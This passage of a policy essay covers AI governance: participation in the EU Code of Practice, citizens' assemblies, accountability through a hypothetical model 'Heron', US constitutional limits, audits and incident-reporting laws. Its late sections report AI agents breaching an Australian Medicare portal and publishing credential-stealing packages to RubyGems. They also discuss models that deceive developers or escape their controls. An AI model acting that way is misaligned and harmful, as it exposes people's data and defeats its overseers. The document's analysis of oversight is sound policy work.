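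Google had the opposite complaint. It told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers. By headcount this was true.

According to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), a Commission spokesman replied that nobody received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part through the same channels. The claim about channels is hard to accept, because the Commission's announcement of the third draft offered dedicated workshops to developers and member states. A better defence would have been that the AI Act gives developers the leading role in drafting such codes and everyone else a supporting one, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, and that only developers would have to carry out the measures. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige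 the Commission to include civil society at all.

The drafts changed in ways the developers wanted. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved from the list of risks that developers had to assess to an optional list, and the third draft moved it. Civil society groups protested in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that the draft had also made checks for child sexual abuse material voluntary. The groups later regained some of what they had lost. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that the final text had important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that developers had also won "important concessions".

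The developers' separate workshops probably mattered less than their power to refuse to sign. Reporters Without Borders walked out, and the drafting continued without it. When Meta said in February 2025 that it would not sign, the Commission had to worry that others would follow and leave the Code unused. While the text was still being drafted, Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission not to underuse its bargaining power, because the Act allowed it to make the Code the official standard even without the companies' signatures. Meta did not sign, but 24 developers had signed by early 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

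Equal speaking time would therefore not have made the participants equal. It would have helped more to send everyone the same text on the same day, publish the minutes within a week, and require the chairs to explain in writing why each risk moved from one list to the other. A campaigner with one colleague could then at least have seen which argument she had to answer.

### The Homeland Security board

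In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which would advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Thirteen ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia, Delta Air Lines and an oil producer. Six came from universities, think tanks, civil rights groups and other non-profits. The other three were public officials: a governor, a mayor and the White House science adviser.

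No trade union, patients' group or foreign government had a seat. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, said he had deliberately left out social media companies. That excluded Meta, then the leading American publisher of models that anyone could download.

Civil rights leaders had better access here than campaigners had in Brussels, because they sat on the board with chief executives. But the board could only advise. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibility for safety among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the board, and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in a single memo. The participants in the EU's process were further from the decision, but a statute required the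 Code, and it is still in force.

### Seats, comments and citizens' assemblies

Reserving seats for the missing groups is the simplest remedy. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls for industry and civil society to create standards together, with a role for creators, users and people affected by AI. A reserved seat can matter a great deal in a close vote, but its effect is not always the one its supporters expect.

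Suppose the Heron board gains a patient, a nurse, a small developer and a foreign official. Previously, the three experts and two officials could win any vote 5 to 4 by voting together. Now they have five of 13 votes and need two of the newcomers to join them. If the patient and the nurse want to block Heron, and the small developer and the foreign official want to use it, the board blocks it 7 to 6. If the nurse instead votes for release because she thinks Heron would help her hospital's security team, the board releases it 7 to 6.

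Whoever appoints a governance body's members can determine what it decides. An agency that picks its own "patient representative" can pick someone likely to agree with it, so patients' organisations should elect the representative instead.

Public comment is open to everybody, but officials cannot tell how many people the comments represent. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced millions of them, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million using software. Language models now make it easy to word each fake comment differently. Comments are still useful for finding facts and arguments that officials have missed, as long as officials don't count them as votes.

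A citizens' assembly avoids this problem because the organisers choose who takes part. They invite people at random, then select from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts and advocates over several days, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations. People who accept may still differ from people who don't, for instance by being more interested in politics.

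Random selection also works badly for small groups with a lot at stake. If 2% of people have jobs that depend on open-source AI, a random panel of 60 has about a 30% chance of including none of them. Reserved seats work better for those groups, while an assembly is better suited to questions in which everybody has a similar stake, such as how much risk to accept.

Several groups of ordinary people have deliberated about AI. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU's Council, 60 randomly selected Belgian residents spent three weekends discussing AI policy. Their recommendations came too late to change the AI Act, because negotiators had agreed on its main terms in December 2023.

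In late 2024 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a larger forum for Meta, which published the results in 2025. About 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey read briefing papers, talked in small online groups and questioned experts. They answered the same survey before and after, which is a good way to see how discussion changes opinions. They supported AI agents that remember past conversations if users were told and could control it. Meta commissioned the forum and treated the answers as advice, and the questions concerned the design of its products rather than who should be able to stop a release.

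An older exercise had a clearer but small effect. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals online. They cast more than 38,000 votes, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial model. The participants voted without discussing the proposals, so the exercise was more like a survey than an assembly.

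Assemblies on other subjects have had more influence when a government committed itself to a next step. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the abortion law in 2017. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. A law on AI could avoid such disappointment by promising less, for example by giving the agency 60 days to accept each recommendation or explain publicly why it had not.

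### What the polls asked

Polls reach people who would never volunteer for a working group or an assembly. Austin cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In a *Wall Street Journal* poll, 57% wanted immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place.

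Poll results depend on the wording of the question. Quinnipiac's wording includes slower development as a downside, but not a lost medical treatment or a Chinese lead. A person who only wants to stop a data centre near her house might say yes to the *Journal*'s combined pause. Gallup's 2025 question was fairer because it described both sides of the choice. Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

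Austin concludes that officials have replaced the will of the people with their own preferences. This is a fair criticism of the general direction of policy, since large majorities gave similar answers to differently worded questions. But officials can't tell from the polls whether an agency should block Heron after two of 30 volunteers broke into a test network. Most respondents have probably never thought about how strict such a test should be, which is a good reason to ask an assembly that has spent three weekends on the question.

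### Competence, secrecy and speed

A citizens' assembly would only have to decide how much risk is worth taking, using experts' estimates. Opponents of wider representation often object that ordinary citizens can't judge a frontier model, which is true, but most legislators can't either. Outsiders also know things that engineers don't. A brief from the UN's scientific panel reports that models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. An evaluator who speaks only English could test a model for a month without discovering that it answers dangerous questions in one of these languages.

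Secrecy is a stronger objection. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may reveal how to build one, so sharing the results with 60 strangers could be dangerous. One answer is to appoint an advocate with a security clearance. Since 2015, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to appoint cleared outsiders to argue for privacy in cases closed to the public. A cleared advocate could represent patients in a closed hearing on Heron, though they would have to trust her because she couldn't tell them much.

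Speed is the most practical problem. The EU's Code took more than nine months, whereas GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to public release in 13 days. No assembly can work that fast, so an assembly shouldn't rule on individual models. It could meet once a year to decide which harms matter most and how much evidence should be enough to delay a release, and the agency could apply those decisions within days. If a model had an ability nobody had considered, a few former members could meet within a week to advise. Belgium's German-speaking region has had a similar arrangement since 2019, in which a permanent citizens' council sets the topics for new assemblies and follows up on their recommendations.

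### Other countries

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. It asks companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment. It asks governments for common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise in every region. It asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

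More than 30 countries had signed the call by October. The United States and China had not joined at the launch (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026), so it began without the two governments with the most power over frontier developers. Over half of the first 20 countries were European, two were in sub-Saharan Africa and none was in Latin America or the Caribbean.

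Other governments want quite different things. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their speeches from the same week. Mottley wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but warned that slowing it "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia". India defended each nation's right to develop its own models, and Argentina promised not to regulate in advance. A single seat for "the rest of the world" would be useless, because no one could represent both Norway and Argentina.

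In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the call's demands for testing and shared expertise but doubts the need for a new central institution. He prefers a network of national and regional institutes that test models by comparable methods and share their findings. His model is the internet, where one organisation develops technical standards, others coordinate addresses in their regions, and none runs the whole system. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, separate teams formed in many countries and sectors to respond to such incidents, and in 1990 they set up a forum to exchange information.

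This would help governments gain knowledge that most of them lack. Komaitis argues that a government can't decide how to use AI if all its evidence comes from developers or from assessments made elsewhere. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a danger in a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. It would also let people in many countries take part in the work without waiting for a treaty.

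The comparison is weaker on power. The teams that fought computer worms mostly worked for, or with, the owners of the affected networks, who wanted their help. An institute in Nairobi can't examine Heron unless Larkspur lets it, and it can't make Larkspur repair any fault it finds. Komaitis admits that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was, and he asks for "controlled model access", but a network of institutes can't compel a company to grant that access on its own.

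An international institution without the United States and China couldn't compel Larkspur either, though its members could refuse to let Larkspur sell in their countries. President Macron argued in a message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept a set of safety principles, the Paris Call for AI Security, before they can enter a market. Mottley similarly wants to make a right to switch off a model a condition of sale. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would have little leverage alone, but thirty countries including Germany, Canada and Australia would have a lot if they all demanded the same thing.

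The two plans are therefore easier to combine than Komaitis's title suggests. The institutes could do the testing, and an agreement among governments could oblige any company selling in their countries to give the institutes access. At the Barbados summit, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI processors, which institutes in poorer countries would need to run their own tests.

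Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there. He said that 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. This is a strong case for hearing affected countries at the UN, but a weaker one for letting the UN decide, since a rule that needs nearly 200 governments to agree may be adopted long after the model it was meant for is released.

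## Accountability

Accountability comes mostly after a decision, when someone has to answer for the result, whereas seats on a board and citizens' assemblies let people influence the decision beforehand. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

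If Larkspur publishes Heron's test scores on its website, it is transparent, but nobody has the job of questioning the scores, and Larkspur can ignore anyone who does. If an agency can demand the scores Larkspur left out, decide that Larkspur misled it and impose a fine, Larkspur is accountable to the agency. The consequences don't have to be formal penalties. Bovens points out that an ombudsman with no power to punish anyone can still be very effective at getting redress for victims.

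Under the September accord, the main forum is a committee of the developer's own board. Executives may have to answer to their directors, but the accord doesn't require the company to answer to anyone outside it.

### The problem of many hands

Accountability gets harder when several parties share a decision, because each can blame another. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Many people handle a policy, and some of the people who shaped it leave before anyone can see that it has failed. He says this results in practices and decisions with no identifiable author.

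Suppose a developer, Larkspur, runs a 40-hour trial of its model, Heron, on a copy of a hospital network. No volunteers break in on the first day, but two do on the second. Larkspur gives its outside evaluator, Calder, only the first day's records. Calder passes Heron and mentions in an appendix that it saw one day's records. A board of four developers' representatives, three independent experts and two officials certifies the model by six votes to three in a closed meeting. The supervisor has 30 days to object and does not. In August a criminal uses Heron to shut down a hospital, and three patients die.

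Larkspur's managers say no rule specified which records they had to hand over. Calder says it can only assess what it receives. The board relied on Calder, and the supervisor relied on the board. All of this may be true. The engineer who put the file together has moved to a competitor.

The table shows who would be accountable under American law if audit reports were confidential, the board kept its votes secret and Congress had passed no special rules on liability.

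| | Must explain itself to | Can the patients' families sue? | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur | The supervisor, and a court if the families sue | Yes, for negligence | The supervisor can fine it, and its directors can dismiss managers |
| Calder | Larkspur, and any agency that licenses it | Perhaps, if they can show that Calder owed them a duty of care | The agency can revoke its licence |
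| The board | The supervisor | Probably not, since courts usually protect self-regulatory bodies from damages claims over regulatory decisions | The supervisor may be able to punish the body as a whole |
| The supervisor | The president and Congress | Probably not, since federal law bars most claims over officials' policy judgements | The president can dismiss its head |

The board certified Heron, but the families have almost no way to hold the board accountable. Under Thomas's plan for a self-regulatory organisation, only the board could remove its members. The families also can't tell which three members voted against Heron.

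Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation responsible, or its head, or every member, or each person for their own part. Suing Larkspur as a company is easiest, because the families don't have to find the engineer. Dismissing the supervisor's head is also simple, but that official may never have seen Heron's file. Bovens thinks blaming every member suits only special cases, such as small bodies that decide together. The Heron board is small enough, but blaming all its members would punish those who were right.

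He considers individual judgement the fairest approach, but it depends on good records of who did what. The licensed safety officers in Thomas's plan would create one such record by signing off on a model's tests. The officer who signed Heron's file would be personally accountable and could lose her licence. That might be unfair if a manager had kept the second day's records from her too, so her signature should come with a list of the records she saw.

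### Publication, recorded votes and liability

If the law required Calder to publish its report two weeks before the board voted, a hospital's security team could read the appendix and ask what happened on the second day, and the board might postpone its decision. A report published only after the attack would help the families' lawyers but not the patients. Early publication works here because Calder admitted that it had seen only part of the trial. A law should therefore require evaluators to list the records they asked for and did not get.

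If the board recorded its votes, and the two officials joined the four developers' representatives in voting for Heron, Congress could ask the officials why they had sided with the developers against all three experts. Knowing this beforehand might prompt the officials to read the appendix.

In 1993, members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that the public would eventually read transcripts of their meetings. In a 2018 study of those transcripts, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found signs that less experienced members then prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. The benefit of better preparation appeared to outweigh the harm from conformity. An AI board could probably get much of that benefit by publishing votes and written reasons while keeping its discussions private. Published votes may still make members too cautious, because a member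 who wrongly blocks a model will rarely face an identifiable victim.

Liability rules determine how much victims recover when one of the responsible companies can't pay its share. Suppose a court awards the families $30 million and finds Larkspur 70% responsible and Calder 30%, but Calder has only $2 million. If each company pays no more than its own share, the families get $21 million from Larkspur and $2 million from Calder, and lose the other $7 million. If the law lets them collect the full amount from either company, Larkspur has to cover that $7 million too, for a total of $28 million. The families then receive the full award, and Larkspur has a good reason to hire an evaluator with adequate insurance. Larkspur would object, with some justification, that it was paying for Calder's mistakes as well as its own.

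Under a safe harbour like Ball's, showing ordinary carelessness would not be enough, so the case would probably depend on whether someone left out the second day's records on purpose. If Larkspur had no duty to keep its logs, the families might never find out.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work because it cannot employ enough specialists itself. These employees represent the FAA, but their employer still pays them. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

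The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered the software repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

In September 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed bad technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure.

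In 2019 a panel of aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA had an inadequate understanding of MCAS because the information it received was fragmented. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and some FAA staff who needed to know about the change did not. An AI evaluator who receives only one day's records has a similar problem.

The company bore most of the consequences. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA, including about $1.8 billion for its airline customers. Its chief executive lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in pay and benefits. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

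A law Congress passed in December 2020 now requires the FAA to approve each company employee who does certification work on the agency's behalf, and to provide advisers whom these employees can consult. Managers who interfere with them can face penalties, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's own reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, partly because of how Boeing still handled salaries and furlough rankings.

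The two crashes are a reason not to rely on Larkspur's safety officers to report bad news about Heron while Larkspur sets their pay. They do not show that delegation always fails, because the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer. Licensing the officers and letting them report directly to the regulator would help. Government evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would be safer for the most dangerous tests.

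### What a private body may do

American constitutional law limits how much power Congress can give to a private regulator. In *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the Congressional Research Service traces the limit to two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours that also bound smaller companies. Four years later it upheld a version in which industry boards only proposed prices and other rules, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

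A private body may therefore help to regulate an industry if it works under an agency that has authority over it. The Court made this test fairly easy to pass in 2025, when it held that a private body's recommendations must not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". So an AI supervisor could approve every rule its industry body sent without changing a word and still satisfy the Court, but that wouldn't have helped the hospital's patients. A rule that took effect only because the supervisor stayed silent for 30 days would be much easier to challenge.

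The law is less settled on whether a private body can enforce rules. Congress lets a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce rules for thoroughbred racing under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, accepted the rulemaking because the FTC can rewrite the Authority's rules. But it struck down the enforcement powers because the Authority could investigate, issue fines and go to court without the FTC's permission. The FTC could reverse a penalty later, but the judges thought that would be too late, partly because a company might settle first.

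The Sixth Circuit disagreed in a similar case. It held that later review was enough in at least some cases, and that the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission before acting. By September 2026, parties from both cases had asked the Supreme Court to review them.

Thomas recognises that giving an AI body exclusive enforcement power would raise this problem, so he would let its supervisor enforce the rules alongside it. His proposal may not satisfy the Fifth Circuit if the body could still punish Larkspur on its own and the supervisor could act only on appeal. A safer statute would require the supervisor's consent before the body opened a formal case, and let the supervisor stop a case at any time. This would slow minor cases, but make a named official responsible for each decision to prosecute or drop a case.

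Another challenge concerns who chooses the directors. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry, 2026) argues that if Congress gives a private body government power, its directors must be appointed under the rules for federal officers. For senior officers, that normally means the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument for the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority because it considers the Authority private. If Berry's view prevailed, AI developers could not elect the directors of a body that enforced federal rules.

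Congress could instead have the government appoint most of the board. But courts might then treat the body as part of the government, as they have treated the passenger railway Amtrak, and the president's power over federal officers would become an issue.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In June 2026, the Supreme Court expanded the president's power to remove officials. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners the year before, although a statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court ruled six to three that this protection was unconstitutional.

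The majority held that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them. It counted three of the FTC's activities as executive: making rules with the force of law, deciding cases against companies, and suing them on behalf of the United States. An agency that could block Heron would almost certainly do at least one of these, so Congress probably could not protect the agency's leaders from dismissal.

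The Court left some room for other arrangements. In another case decided the same day, it upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of that institution's unusual history. In *Slaughter*, the Court also accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work if they exercise no executive power, and it distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform. Congress could therefore probably protect the head of an office that studied AI accidents and reported to Congress. The Court did not decide how far the president may directly remove lower-ranking officials, which could matter for the people who test models.

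The majority defended its ruling partly on grounds of accountability, quoting an earlier decision: "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." If officials answer to the president, voters know whom to blame. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of many hands, and it would work fairly well if a president ignored a series of AI disasters. It works badly for a single model, because elections are about much more than AI and a second-term president can't run again. The president could also use the removal power to punish an official who had been right to try to block Heron.

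Congress still has some ways to limit the White House's influence. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), also by the Congressional Research Service, suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present or a supermajority for each decision. On a commission balanced between the parties, a supermajority would need at least one vote from the minority. But a president could fire the minority members and leave the commission unable to act, which would benefit Larkspur if models may go on sale unless the commission blocks them.

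Procedural rules look more promising. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies must carry out their work. Congress could therefore still require published reasons and court review, and could add a public record of each commissioner's vote. The president could still replace the commissioners, but the public could more easily see what changed afterwards.

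### Confidential audits

Under Google's FARO plan, outside auditors would send all their final reports to the regulator confidentially. Google's reasons are that someone might misuse sensitive security findings and that publication could expose a company's intellectual property. Developers could respond to an auditor's findings, with a plan for correcting any problems, before the report became final.

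These reasons justify keeping some details secret. If an auditor discovers how to get around Heron's safeguards, publishing the method before Larkspur has fixed the fault would help criminals. Letting Larkspur respond early may also get the fault fixed sooner. But these reasons don't justify hiding that an auditor found a serious fault, or how long Larkspur took to fix it. If every report were secret, the FARO could still judge Larkspur, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the FARO had been too lenient.

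Google also wants auditors to work from predefined sets of documents, which would make audits consistent and reduce the risk of leaks. But those sets might not include the records from the second day of Heron's trial. Auditors should at least be able to request other documents and report any refusal.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, one of Google's precedents, has a better rule on secrecy. It publishes part of each inspection report on an audit firm but keeps criticisms of the firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months, then publishes them if the firm has not dealt with them. An AI regulator could publish the seriousness of each finding at once and the details after a deadline, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. The final report should also include what the auditor first found, so that a quick repair doesn't keep the fault out of the record.

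### Reporting incidents

Overseers can't hold an AI company to account for an incident they don't know about. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

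The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds large gaps in this duty. Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the models inside them. The definition covers deaths and serious injuries, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so if a model broke into a company's computers without damaging them, its developer might not have to report it.

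The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the law, but they do not bind companies or courts. It is also unclear how far the duty extends to models that a developer uses only internally. That could leave out some of the most capable models, since a company may run a model for months before it passes its safety tests.

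OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded the RubyGems software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. Legal uncertainty may partly explain this, which is a good reason for the Commission to say clearly which incidents companies must report.

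California's 2025 disclosure law, SB 53, has different gaps. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) assess the law a year after it passed. They call it a critical first step and note that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but say California still has to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One author now works at Anthropic, which is subject to the law, and another at the California emergency services office that receives the reports.

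LawAI is more critical of the reporting rules. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or injury. A third category requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but a developer can't confidently judge whether it does. The Australian breach would probably fall outside all four categories, since nobody has reported an injury or enormous losses.

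Even when an incident counts, the developer only has to give its date, a "short and plain" description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. SB 53 does not let the emergency office demand an investigation or a follow-up report. In Bovens's terms, the office is a forum that receives an explanation but has little power to ask questions. The public sees only a yearly summary.

LawAI recommends requiring developers to report events that are easy to observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is hurt. It also recommends letting the state demand records and testimony, and requiring developers to keep evidence for five years. The office would receive more reports of trivial incidents, but that is worth accepting to learn about a fault before it kills someone. The governor has already ordered officials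 to recommend changes to the law.

Developers may report more if reporting carries less legal risk. Under the EU's code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further by protecting companies from some sanctions if they report, as aviation regulators do. This protection should not block victims' claims, because victims gain nothing from a developer's honesty if they lose the right to compensation.

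Even with these changes, Australia might not have learned of the breach, because the reports would have gone to Brussels or Sacramento. A developer whose model enters someone else's system without permission should also have to tell the system's owner, perhaps within 72 hours of discovering the intrusion. This rule should include LawAI's proposed duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures, because a developer could otherwise avoid the deadline by not checking its logs.
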